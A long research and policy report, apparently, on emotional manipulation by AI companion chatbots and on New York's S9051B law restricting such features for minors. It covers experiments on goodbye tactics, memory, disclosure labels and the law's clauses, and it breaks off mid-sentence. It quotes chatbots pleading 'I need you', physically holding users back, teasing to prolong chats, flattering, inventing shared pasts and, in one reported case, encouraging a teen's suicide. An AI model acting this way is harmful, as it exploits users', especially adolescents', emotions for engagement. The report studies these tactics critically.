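The replies classed as "manipulative" varied widely. The most common tactic, in 34% of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a polite host might also do. Another 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, 20% pressed the user to answer a question, 16% hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie, 13% described holding the user back, often physically, and 3% ignored the user's goodbye. Replies implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot therefore made up about 8% of all replies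 on the five apps that used any of these tactics.

### How long people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

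| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

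All five kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The researchers report up to 14 times as much engagement, but that figure is large mainly because people did almost nothing after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds on average.

The most effective reply also claimed no feeling. It hinted at one more thing, and people wrote back because they were curious what it was. The plea "I need you", which is much closer to what worries legislators, added only about 26 seconds. A law that banned claimed feelings but allowed teasers would still permit the most effective reply.

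In the researchers' analysis, curiosity explained part of the teaser's effect, and anger explained part of the extra messages after all five replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing. Participants repeated that they were leaving in about three-quarters of these conversations and were polite about it in 43%. One participant reassured a pleading Jessie that it had "been more than enough", and another cheerfully told Jessie that it was about to stop existing.

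The absence of guilt may not hold for regular users. De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt after a single short conversation, because people usually feel guilty toward someone they are already close to. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. In a follow-up to the goodbye experiment, the teaser worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but the follow-up did not test the plea, and fifteen minutes is too short to represent regular use.

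Participants also said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so presumably few urgently needed to leave. An extra minute matters more to a teenager who is trying to sleep, especially if the chatbot pleads again at the next goodbye. The participants' average age was 42, and De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents to future research.

### Resentment at the cruder tactics

In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the six replies as if it came from an app they used. They then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to give up the app and how much the company deserved to be sued. The average likelihood of giving up the app was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm, 70 when it said it needed them and 60 when it complained about not getting an answer. Grabbing the user and claiming to need them also raised the average rating for suing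 the company to 37 and 31, compared with 17 after the neutral goodbye.

The teaser provoked no measurable resentment on any of these questions. So companies have a commercial reason to drop the cruder appeals, but much less reason to drop the teaser, which kept people longest. If adolescents react the same way, regulating teasers would add the most to existing commercial pressure.

Adolescents may react differently. Adults who had no bond with the chatbot found its plea to stay creepy and clingy, but a 14-year-old who has talked to the same character for months may take it seriously.

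### Telling users that the chatbot is a machine

A natural remedy is to remind users that the chatbot doesn't feel anything, as New York and California already require companies to do.

The second study by Kleinert et al. is the clearest test of labeling a conversation partner as an AI. The researchers told some students that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, regardless of who had written the answers. Closeness afterwards averaged 3.72 on a seven-point scale with the AI label and 4.17 with the human one. Closeness still grew by about one point during the conversation under the AI label, so the label weakened the bond but didn't prevent it. Students who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote answers about 8% shorter.

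A reminder on a companion app would probably have less effect than the label in the experiment, which separated people who knew they were talking to an AI from people who believed they had a human partner. Companion users generally know they are talking to an AI. Banks and Li's description of Jackie as having no mind or emotion was more like a real disclaimer, and it made only a modest difference. *CompanionSim* (2026), which develops synthetic data for studying relationships with AI, found that chatbots were slightly less likable and less trusted when they stated that they were AI. Dismissing what the user had said was about three times as strongly linked to lower trust in the chatbot's competence. These are correlations, though, and the chatbots may have stated that they were AI in conversations that were already going badly.

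Repetition could weaken a reminder further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that warnings that AI output might be wrong did not substantially reduce trust. People who were used to AI products seemed to treat the warnings as background text. One participant even trusted the information more, because the warning made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A chatbot that keeps admitting it is only a machine might also seem honest, although the study tested warnings about accuracy, not reminders about feelings.

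In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminders could do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip. Since confiding makes people feel closer, a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken.

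The experiments don't support the first step of that argument. Students in the study by Kleinert et al. disclosed about as much under either label. PsyPost's *study finds users disclose more to ai chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults disclosed more when the chatbot was introduced as human, the opposite of what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo predict. But both experiments involved first meetings with a stranger. Neither tested the situation of a teenager with a secret that could spread around the school, who has more reason to prefer a machine.

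They also argue that people who get comfort from a chatbot may be sad that it isn't human. Laestadius suggests that reminding an isolated person of this could make them feel even more alone. Campos-Castillo raises the more extreme possibility that a reminder could encourage someone to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot, and notes that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. One message can't show that reminders cause such thoughts, but it is a good reason to test reminders before requiring chatbots to give them to users in crisis.

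The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment on lonely users, so it does not establish the harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk depends on the conversation, and they don't reject all reminders. They want research on when to send a reminder and when to hold it back. According to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, they also want research on the best wording.

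Teenagers' own accounts suggest that those who are distressed by their attachment to a chatbot often know that it is artificial. In the teen-relevant Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, this knowledge did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise found that people in online discussions attached emotional significance to conversations with AI that they knew to be artificial.

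These posts can't show that reminders fail on average, because a teenager who remembered that the chatbot was a program and logged off had little reason to write about it. Being reminded of this just as the chatbot asks you to stay may also have more effect than knowing it in general. But the posts count against relying on reminders alone for teenagers who are already attached, because they may know that the chatbot is a program and feel guilty anyway.

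A company could also comply with a reminder rule while its chatbot kept sending pleas to stay. A teenager would then read "I need you" beside a notice that the chatbot needs nothing. Removing the pleas avoids that contradiction and is evidently feasible, since Flourish let the user leave without one in all 200 of its test conversations.

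## Memory of the user

Memory has the most obvious practical use of any humanlike feature, because it saves users from having to explain things like their family situation again in each conversation. It may also make separate conversations feel like a relationship. Two randomised trials in adults found that memory had little effect on how people felt about a chatbot, but people who have used companion chatbots for months often describe shared memories as central to the bond.

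### How a chatbot remembers

The language model behind a chatbot normally doesn't change when somebody talks to it. For each reply, it receives a block of text and continues it, and nothing outside that block can affect the reply. To give a chatbot memory, a company saves information about the user and adds some of it to the text that the model receives. There are three main sources:

- Memory within a session comes from the current conversation. The software includes the messages so far, or at least the most recent ones.
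- Memory across sessions comes from earlier conversations. The software stores or summarises them and puts the relevant parts into the model's input next time.
- Memory from a profile comes from outside the conversations, for example from a questionnaire or another app.

In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a stress-support chatbot they built for adults. Its input includes the 12 most recent messages, a one-paragraph summary of all earlier conversations, and a description of data from a ring that tracks sleep and heart rate. A language model writes the summary before each session, noting recurring worries, what the user has tried and which replies helped. The ring produces about 160 measurements a day, which is too many to include, so the software compares them with the user's average and describes what has changed.

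A rule on memory could apply to what a company stores about the user, what it puts into the model's input, or what the chatbot mentions. It could hardly forbid memory within a session, because a chatbot needs the earlier messages to hold a conversation.

### A month with and without memory

The four-week trial of warmth by Kirk and colleagues also tested memory across sessions. It randomly assigned 999 participants to a chatbot with memory and 997 to one without. For the memory group, a language model summarised each day's conversation and combined the daily summaries into weekly ones. The summaries covered facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, earlier advice, and anything the chatbot had said about its own identity, so an invented life story could carry over between sessions.

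When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It did move their view of the chatbot 3.0 points from "tool" towards "friend" (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.5) and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious, but warmth had much larger effects on both.

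The evidence on attachment is less complete. Kirk and colleagues plot memory's effects on sadness at the end of the week's conversations, feeling understood, reliance, and comfort with sharing personal things. But they don't give the figures, and they discuss only the effects of warmth and of the subject of conversation. They would probably have mentioned a large effect of memory, and the trial was big enough to find one. Its comparison of personal and political topics, which used groups of almost the same size as the memory comparison, had margins of error of only 2 to 2.5 points on these four measures.

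The analysis could still hide an effect in personal conversations. Half the participants debated government policy, which gives a chatbot little of a personal nature to remember. In simplified form, the main statistical model was:

outcome = *a* + effect of warmth + *b* × memory + *c* × personal topics + other terms

"Memory" is 1 for people whose chatbot had it and 0 for everyone else, and "personal topics" is 1 for personal conversations and 0 for political ones. The other terms let memory's effect vary with warmth and, for repeated measures, with time, but not with the topic. So *b* is roughly an average across both kinds of conversation. If memory added 5 points in personal conversations and 1 point in political ones, *b* would be about 3. Adding the term *d* × memory × personal topics would separate the two effects, giving *b* for political conversations and *b* + *d* for personal ones.

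### Why warm chatbots seem to remember

Chatbots with no memory across sessions still seemed to remember people if they were warm. Among participants who used these chatbots, those with a warm version scored it 13.2 points higher on the memory question than those with a cold one. Kirk and colleagues call this an illusion of personalisation.

One likely reason is that the warm versions sounded invested in the user, and people normally get that from somebody who knows them. "I hope things are a bit easier this week" suggests a shared past but would suit almost anyone. A warm chatbot may also refer to something from ten minutes earlier, and a user who has had 15 conversations may not remember which conversation it came from.

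A language model can also make up a shared past with a user. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), one companion user described having to correct a romantic backstory that the AI had invented for a character. A ban on stored memory would not prevent this, because a model can falsely claim to remember something without any stored data. Users would probably still feel known to some extent under such a ban.

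### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind made memory the main subject of their trial. They had 992 adults talk to a chatbot about their relationships with other people for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers chose each day's topic, such as what makes a relationship healthy or how to set boundaries.

All participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life events. The researchers then randomly gave each participant one of three chatbots. One had no personal information, one received summaries of the participant's earlier sessions, and one received a profile that a language model had written from the questionnaire. The profile described scores in ordinary words, so "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". Participants rated the two chatbots with personal information as much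 more personalised than the one without it.

The table gives the main results in standard deviations, compared with the plain chatbot.

| Outcome | Memory of earlier sessions | Questionnaire profile |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | 0.17 (significant) | 0.10 |
| Self-rated disclosure over the study | 0.00 | −0.05 |
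| Personal details counted in transcripts | 0.25 (borderline) | not significant |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session whichever chatbot people used, or roughly 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. The memory group averaged only 0.03 points higher than the plain-chatbot group. Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect of memory.

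To test over-reliance, the researchers had the AI suggest unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those whose AI had memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. They accepted about half a plausible suggestion more on average, which does not indicate over-reliance. The task measures trust in a chatbot's suggestions, not emotional dependence.

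The results on disclosure are more worrying for privacy. People in all three groups reported similarly deep and intimate conversations, but in the transcripts, people whose chatbot had memory seemed to reveal more. The number of personal details they shared grew about 60% faster from session to session than in the group with the plain chatbot. This result was exploratory, and the difference in the overall average narrowly missed statistical significance. It fits earlier research, cited by Shimgekar and colleagues, in which long-term memory increased what people told a chatbot about their health. If the effect is real, a chatbot that stores personal information also leads people to reveal more of it, perhaps without noticing.

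After five days of getting advice from AI, participants with the plain chatbot or the one with memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile stayed about as comfortable as before with asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that drawing on survey answers makes a chatbot seem more like a machine, and so less of a substitute for a person, whereas recalling yesterday's conversation is more humanlike. But memory can't explain the drop in comfort, because the drop also occurred with the plain chatbot. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the drop came from using AI.

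On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group with the plain chatbot, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot knows things about them before they have any rapport. That could explain the result for the group whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile, but the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet. The researchers point out that it did have instructions on how to personalise its replies. These instructions may have put people off, and they could have affected the other comparisons too.

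Memory also did not make relationships with AI seem more acceptable. By the end of the study, participants overall found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Those whose chatbot had memory found seeking advice and care slightly less acceptable than those whose chatbot did not, and the two groups did not differ on friendship.

### What users say about a shared past

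People who use companions by choice describe memory very differently. Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters, then interviewed eight of them again, mainly about memory. One said that when a character remembered something unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person." Another described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from earlier in their story. A third liked being asked whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet, because the question referred to something the user and the chatbot had been doing together.

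A user can also come to see a shared history as part of who the companion is. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) quote a woman who had been in a relationship with an AI partner, Warm, for six months. She counted "our collaborative memories" among the forms his soul could take, and said she could still feel his essence when the underlying model changed and he spoke differently.

Losing the memories can therefore be painful. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) analysed posts on a Reddit forum for users of Replika and found 866 records about lost continuity. This was the smallest category, but the paper suggests that these incidents caused the most distress. In December 2020, an update wiped users' history with their companions, and users on the forum reacted with grief. The paper calls the update a natural experiment, but it is a weak one because it had no comparison group and users who didn't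 mind had little reason to post.

Losing an entire companion can feel like a death. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users of the Soulmate app holding digital funerals when it shut down. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites earlier research that found people tried to recreate a lost companion on another platform. It also cites evidence that advance warning reduced feelings of loss compared with a sudden ending, particularly among the most attached users. A company that has to delete memories could at least warn users beforehand.

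However, these accounts mix the loss of memory with other losses. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found intense grief over model updates. Users worried about their accumulated history, but they also complained that a companion's personality had changed, sometimes even when the model version was the same. A change in personality may upset people as much as a loss of memory, even if the companion still remembers everything.

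The closest evidence on adolescents comes from Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues classified as probably written by teenagers. They report that service interruptions and platform changes affected how much control users had over the relationship. They also cite earlier work suggesting that when a chatbot forgets a detail, it can feel like a rupture in the relationship rather than a technical fault. None of this shows how often teenagers feel that way, or whether memory made them more attached.

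### Why the trials and the users disagree

The trials may have been too short for a chatbot's memory to go beyond usefully recalling recent topics and amount to a shared past. Participants in Kirk's trial talked to their chatbot for roughly 100 to 200 minutes in total, spread over a month, and those in Akbulut's for 75 to 100 minutes. One of Guo's interviewees had about five sessions a week of 30 to 60 minutes each, so a single week of use could exceed the total in either trial.

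The topic of conversation may also matter. Both trials restricted the topics, and Akbulut's chatbot had instructions to keep the conversation on topic, so participants had less chance to build the private jokes, rituals and continuing stories that companion users describe. Memory would therefore matter less to them than to a teenager who returns to the same romance or adventure every night.

Companion users are also an unrepresentative group to ask, because people who never bonded with a chatbot have mostly stopped using one. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, companion users talked to a generic study chatbot for four weeks. Their views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot, even though it had no shared history with them. Some people are evidently ready to bond with a chatbot from the start, and they may credit its memory of them for an attachment they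 would have formed anyway.

Another possibility is that memory pleases users on some days and irritates them on others, so its average effect could be close to zero even though individual moments matter a lot. Guo's interviewees had many complaints about accurate recall at the wrong moment. One was happily singing karaoke when a companion chatbot asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and was reminded not to have anything cold. The same user had opened up a good deal, but the chatbot still treated them as guarded.

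Finally, losing a chatbot's memory feature is different from never having had it. The trials compared people whose chatbot had memory with people whose chatbot did not, while many of the forum posts come from people whose chatbot remembered them for months and then stopped. Users could get little day-to-day enjoyment from memory and still be much worse off when they lose it. If so, a limit on memory would be harder on teenagers who already have a companion that remembers them than on those who start with one that does not.

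Of these explanations, the length of the trials and the choice of users seem the most important. The trials would underestimate the effect of memory if they were too short, while companion users' accounts would overestimate it if those users are unusually ready to bond. A trial that randomly switched memory on or off for months, in companions that people had chosen themselves, could distinguish these explanations.

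### Memory for support and safety

Memory can help a chatbot support someone over several weeks. The chatbot can avoid repeating advice that failed and detect patterns the user hasn't mentioned, such as three bad nights in a row. Shimgekar and colleagues tested their stress chatbot for four weeks with 60 adults. Half used a version that drew on ring data, and half used one that remembered only past conversations. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the first group and 3.6% in the second, but the difference wasn't significant, and the groups weren't randomised. Because both versions had some memory, the study also can't show whether a chatbot with memory works better than one without it.

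Memory could help a chatbot protect users, but this is hard to test. A teenager might mention suicidal thoughts on Monday and ask an innocent-sounding question about medication on Thursday. A chatbot without memory across sessions would answer without any record of the earlier message. It would also lose a user's statement that they are 13, unless the company stored it elsewhere. Any short time limit on memory, such as New York's twelve-hour limit, has to address this problem.

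But remembering more can also make a chatbot less safe. Akbulut and colleagues warn that a sycophantic chatbot could use personal information to tailor its agreement to the user's worldview. A chatbot that has stored details of a teenager's falling-out with their mother could take the teenager's side much more convincingly than one with no information about the family. Stored conversations are also a privacy risk. People in Kirk's trial were quite comfortable telling a chatbot personal things, with an average score of 68 out of 100 across all conditions.

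Giving users control over memory would address some of these risks. Guo's interviewees wanted to inspect, correct or delete what a companion had stored. One wanted it to ask before using a memory, and to remember a temporary mood for a week at most. Namvarpour and colleagues also recommend user-controlled memory and a way for users to take their data elsewhere. But they note that users may want to keep a history they value while removing sensitive things from it, so a single delete button may not be enough.

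Guo and colleagues distinguish between permission to store a memory, to use it, and to mention it. Based on this distinction, they wrote instructions for a chatbot to check whether a memory is still true, whether the user has closed the topic, and whether the memory helps now. The chatbot should then ignore the memory, use it silently, mention it, or ask first. In one test, a user who had been anxious about an exam wanted to celebrate finishing it. The chatbot brought up the sleepless nights and the fear of failing when it didn't have these instructions, but only suggested a relaxing evening when it did.

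The researchers tested the instructions on 80 scenarios with five models and had two other language models compare the replies written with and without them. One judge chose the replies with the instructions in 36.5% of pairs and those without in 21.3%. The other chose them in 50.8% and 28.0% of pairs, respectively, and the rest were ties. No companion users judged the replies, and the instructions sometimes made replies worse. For example, when a user complained about "that thing", the chatbot refused to guess what it was, although it had information about two likely candidates.

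Instructions like these also can't guarantee that a memory stays out of a reply, because the model still receives the whole history. To enforce a limit for minors, a company would have to remove the forbidden details before they reach the model.

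## Laws that ban particular features for minors

From 1 January 2027, New York will restrict how chatbots use what minors have told them. This is one of twelve restrictions in S9051B, a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. Before she signed it, the law firm Fox Rothschild wrote that New York was about to become the first US state to prohibit chatbot features like these outright for minors. Earlier state laws relied mainly on telling users that they were talking to a machine.

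### Which chatbots the law covers

S9051B's definition of a "covered AI companion" covers much more than companion chatbots. The signed text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), includes any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". ChatGPT seems to fit that description as well as Character.AI does. The bill's first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), used the same definition for an "advanced chatbot", so the change of term did not narrow the bill's scope.

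The law exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer service chatbots and tools for efficiency, research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A homework helper built on a general language model would qualify only if it refused to discuss unrelated topics, such as a breakup.

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). But a homework helper without an exemption would still be legal if it left out the twelve features for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. The warning is more persuasive if companies can't tell what the twelve features are, because they may then withdraw a useful product to be safe.

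### Enforcement and the start date

The attorney general enforces the law and can sue over a violation that has happened or is about to happen. A court can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, make a company give up its profits from the violation, and order it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data. The attorney general can also write regulations, including ones that add new features to the banned list.

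The January version would also have let injured users sue for punitive damages. If a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and the user then harmed themselves, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company showed otherwise. The Business Council (2026) opposed an amended version of the bill, arguing that private lawsuits with punitive damages would discourage useful products. The signed version dropped such lawsuits.

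*New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) found no regulations, enforcement actions or court decisions under the law as of 30 October. NetChoice, a technology trade association, sued New York in November over a different law, which requires state-written warnings on websites (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

The signed text gives a start date of 1 January 2027, as do news reports by Levy and by Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. Bot Mutiny saw another report that gave 1 June 2027 and couldn't reconcile the two. A delay is possible, because New York's governors sometimes agree on amendments when they sign a bill, and the legislature passes them the following year. Without a delay, companies have 65 days between the signing and the start date, instead of the 180 days in the January version of the bill.

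A short deadline could hurt teenagers who already have a companion chatbot. The *Model State Law*, a template from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, warns that abrupt updates have set off mental health crises in dependent users. It recommends closing the product to new users while winding it down slowly for existing ones. S9051B has no such transition.

### Dangerous and sexual content

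Three of the twelve categories would make sense even if humanlike features were harmless. They forbid a chatbot to:

- endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, illegal drug or alcohol use, or substance abuse (clause i);
- encourage a user to keep the conversations secret, to withdraw from other people, or to avoid seeking help from professionals or suitable adults (clause j);
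- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material (clause l).

Much of the public case for the law concerned the first of these. At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The letter is a good reason for that rule but weak support for the law's rule against personal opinions.

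The content rules also have drafting problems. Telling a teenager which drugs are dangerous to combine might prevent a death, but it might also "facilitate" drug use. The signed law's rule on sexual content uses a narrower part of the federal definition than the January version did. That part mostly requires the material to be graphic or lascivious, which leaves more room for sex education. Legislators also removed "substantial physical harm to others" from the list in clause i, so the signed law has no specific ban on chatbots encouraging a teenager to attack a classmate.

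### Limits on humanlike behaviour

The other nine categories cover how the chatbot presents itself, what it remembers and how it keeps users engaged. One of them, clause h, lets the attorney general add features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The table lists the evidence from earlier sections on the remaining eight. The middle column gives the best test of each feature on its own. "Mixed" means the experiment changed several features at once, as in Kim and colleagues' comparison of a best-friend chatbot with a transparent one.

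| What the law forbids | Best test of the feature alone | Evidence on adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Suggesting it is human, alive or has human emotions | Adult trial: emotional language made people pity a chatbot | Adolescent trial, mixed |
| (b) Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | None found | Adolescent trial, mixed: most preferred the best-friend style |
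| (c) Personal opinions | None found | None found |
| (c) Emotional appeals | Adult trial: "I need you" kept people about 26 seconds longer | Observational: posts about guilt and obligation |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | Adult trial: agreement made people less willing to apologise | Adolescent trial, mixed, for praise; none found for agreement |
| (e) Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | None found | None found |
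| (f) Using personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Adult trial: no clear effect on closeness | Observational: posts about disrupted relationships |
| (g) Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Adult trial: describing a companion as having a mind made a modest difference | Observational: some teenagers were attached despite knowing |
| (k) Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | None found; the adult trial of goodbyes tested tactics that overrode no guardrail | None found |

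None of these studies is a trial showing that a feature harms teenagers. The one adolescent experiment measured which chatbot they liked after reading two short conversations. The features may still be harmful, and a legislature may reasonably act before anyone has run a year-long trial on 13-year-olds. But without trial evidence of harm, the drawbacks of each rule should count for a lot, and they differ greatly. Banning claims of sadness would make a chatbot little less useful, while restricting its memory could make it forget a user's allergy.

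The evidence is strongest for flattery, at least in adults, and weakest for opinions and unprompted emotional questions. Clause c covers opinions whether or not the user asks for one, so a chatbot couldn't name a favourite film even if a teenager asked. It could presumably still compare two essay openings, as long as it wrote "the second is clearer" instead of "I think the second is clearer". Leaving out "I think" is easy, but readers would lose a sign that the judgement may be wrong.

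The list doesn't include names, faces or voices, which fits the weak evidence that they matter. Legislators also dropped the January version's clause banning the words "I", "my" and "me". A human name or photograph could still violate clause a if it suggested that the chatbot was a person.

Clause a would also restrict much role-play. It covers suggestions that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has emotions. That would rule out the romantic characters that worried legislators, and apparently also a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson. The clause has no exception for role-play that the user requests, even though a student who asked to interview Lincoln is unlikely to be deceived.

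### The ignored student's two chatbots

Kim and colleagues' two conversations show how the law might work in practice. In both, a student plans to speak up after classmates ignored their ideas.

The best-friend chatbot would break the law several times in under 180 words. "I care, and I'm always here to listen" claims an emotion and implies a personal relationship, which falls under clauses a and b. The chatbot also claims an emotion when it says it hates what the classmates did. "I've got your back no matter what happens" also implies a relationship, and promising to support someone whatever they do is close to a definition of sycophancy.

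The transparent chatbot does much better. It mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it discusses other students' feelings in response to a complaint the student made. But it also tells the student that the plan "seems like a thoughtful decision."

It is unclear whether that is flattery, which usually means insincere or excessive praise. A program's sincerity is hard to test, so the remaining question is whether the student deserved the praise, and in this case the plan was sensible. The January version would have settled the matter, because it banned only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The signed version bans flattery of any kind and doesn't define it. The word "seems" might also make the sentence a personal opinion under clause c.

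A cautious company could replace the praise with a reason, such as "Raising it tomorrow gives the group a chance to fix it." That might be better advice anyway, but a rule that discouraged all praise of children would be strange.

Brinsa relays a harder example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. A child confides something and the chatbot answers, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." Clause a covers the claim to feel pride. If the company changes the reply to "Telling someone was a good step", the chatbot is still encouraging the child, so the question about flattery remains.

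This difficulty could skew enforcement. Warm phrases are easier to find than flattery, so companies may remove them quickly and leave much of the flattery in place. If the experiments on tone in adults are right, removing the warm phrases could make the remaining flattery harder to notice.

### What a chatbot could say to a distressed teenager

Clause e forbids unprompted emotional questions and remarks that go "beyond a direct response to a user prompt". It probably still allows ordinary sympathy if the teenager raises the subject. The table applies the law to some replies to a teenager who writes that they can't cope with school any more.

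| Reply | Likely status for minors |
|---|---|
| "That sounds really hard." | Allowed, as a direct response |
| "Are you thinking about hurting yourself?" | Probably allowed, as a direct response |
| "Is there an adult you could tell tonight?" | Allowed |
| "I'm worried about you." | Forbidden, as a claimed emotion |
| "You can always come to me." | Probably forbidden, as implying a relationship |
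| "On Monday you told me you wanted to die." | Forbidden, if Monday was an earlier session |

So a chatbot could still be kind and direct a teenager to help. The law is more of a problem when the teenager doesn't mention feelings. If someone asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, a careful pharmacist might ask whether everything is all right. A chatbot that asked the same question might violate clause e, which bans unprompted emotional questions and has no exception for safety.

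New York's older companion law, like the eleven other state laws compared in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 2026), requires a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to crisis services. S9051B leaves that law in force, so a court would probably try to read the two together and allow safety questions. But the older law covers a narrower group of products, and a question about painkillers may not contain a suicidal statement.

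The memory clause creates the clearest conflict with safety. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. The same limit would apply if the child had mentioned suicidal thoughts.

The chatbot can use such information for twelve hours at most, and only during the same session. The law doesn't define a session. If closing the app ends one, a teenager who reopens it ten minutes later has to explain everything again, but if a session can last all day, the chatbot can use the information for the full twelve hours.

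LaCasse reports Hochul as saying that chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's health, but the clause forbids only the use of that information, not its storage. It also applies only to information that came "from the user", so a chatbot could perhaps use a child's allergy if a parent entered it in a settings page. That wouldn't work for something a teenager won't tell a parent.

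The adult trials found little, so this looks like the weakest of the clauses on humanlike features as drafted. Protecting privacy is a better reason for it than preventing attachment, and an exception for health and safety would reduce that privacy only slightly.

### How strict is "at any point"?

The law applies to design features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether one unexpected reply could make a company liable. This matters because language models produce varied and occasionally odd text. A court could decide that one such reply isn't a "design feature", but the law doesn't settle the question or define a violation for the purpose of the $25,000 penalty.

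Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. She questioned where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. This uncertainty could complicate enforcement, and vague wording may also raise constitutional questions.

There is a case for broad wording, however, because a company could quickly get around a list of forbidden phrases by replacing "I missed you" with "it was quiet without you". Regulations can also supply detail that a statute leaves out. The attorney general's office may already have views on the matter, because it helped develop the original bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*.

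The engagement clause seems too narrow in comparison, because it covers only outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. The teaser that kept adults chatting longest in the experiment on goodbyes needn't override any guardrail, so it may well be legal. The clause also appears to measure a chatbot against its own guardrails, so it restricts a chatbot less if the company has given it few of them. The attorney general could probably act against teasers under clause h, but would have to show that they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

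### Testing for compliance

A compliance test needs conversations of several turns, like those in AnthroBench, the test from *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. AnthroBench uses language models both to play the user and to label the replies. In a study where 1,101 participants talked to chatbots, the behaviours that AnthroBench measures predicted how humanlike the participants found the chatbots.

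A regulator couldn't simply adopt AnthroBench's scores. The most common behaviours it found were first-person pronouns, which New York decided not to ban, and relationship-building such as empathy and validation, which New York allows in part. A chatbot could score high and be legal, or score low and still break the memory clause.

A test for S9051B would need different methods for different clauses:

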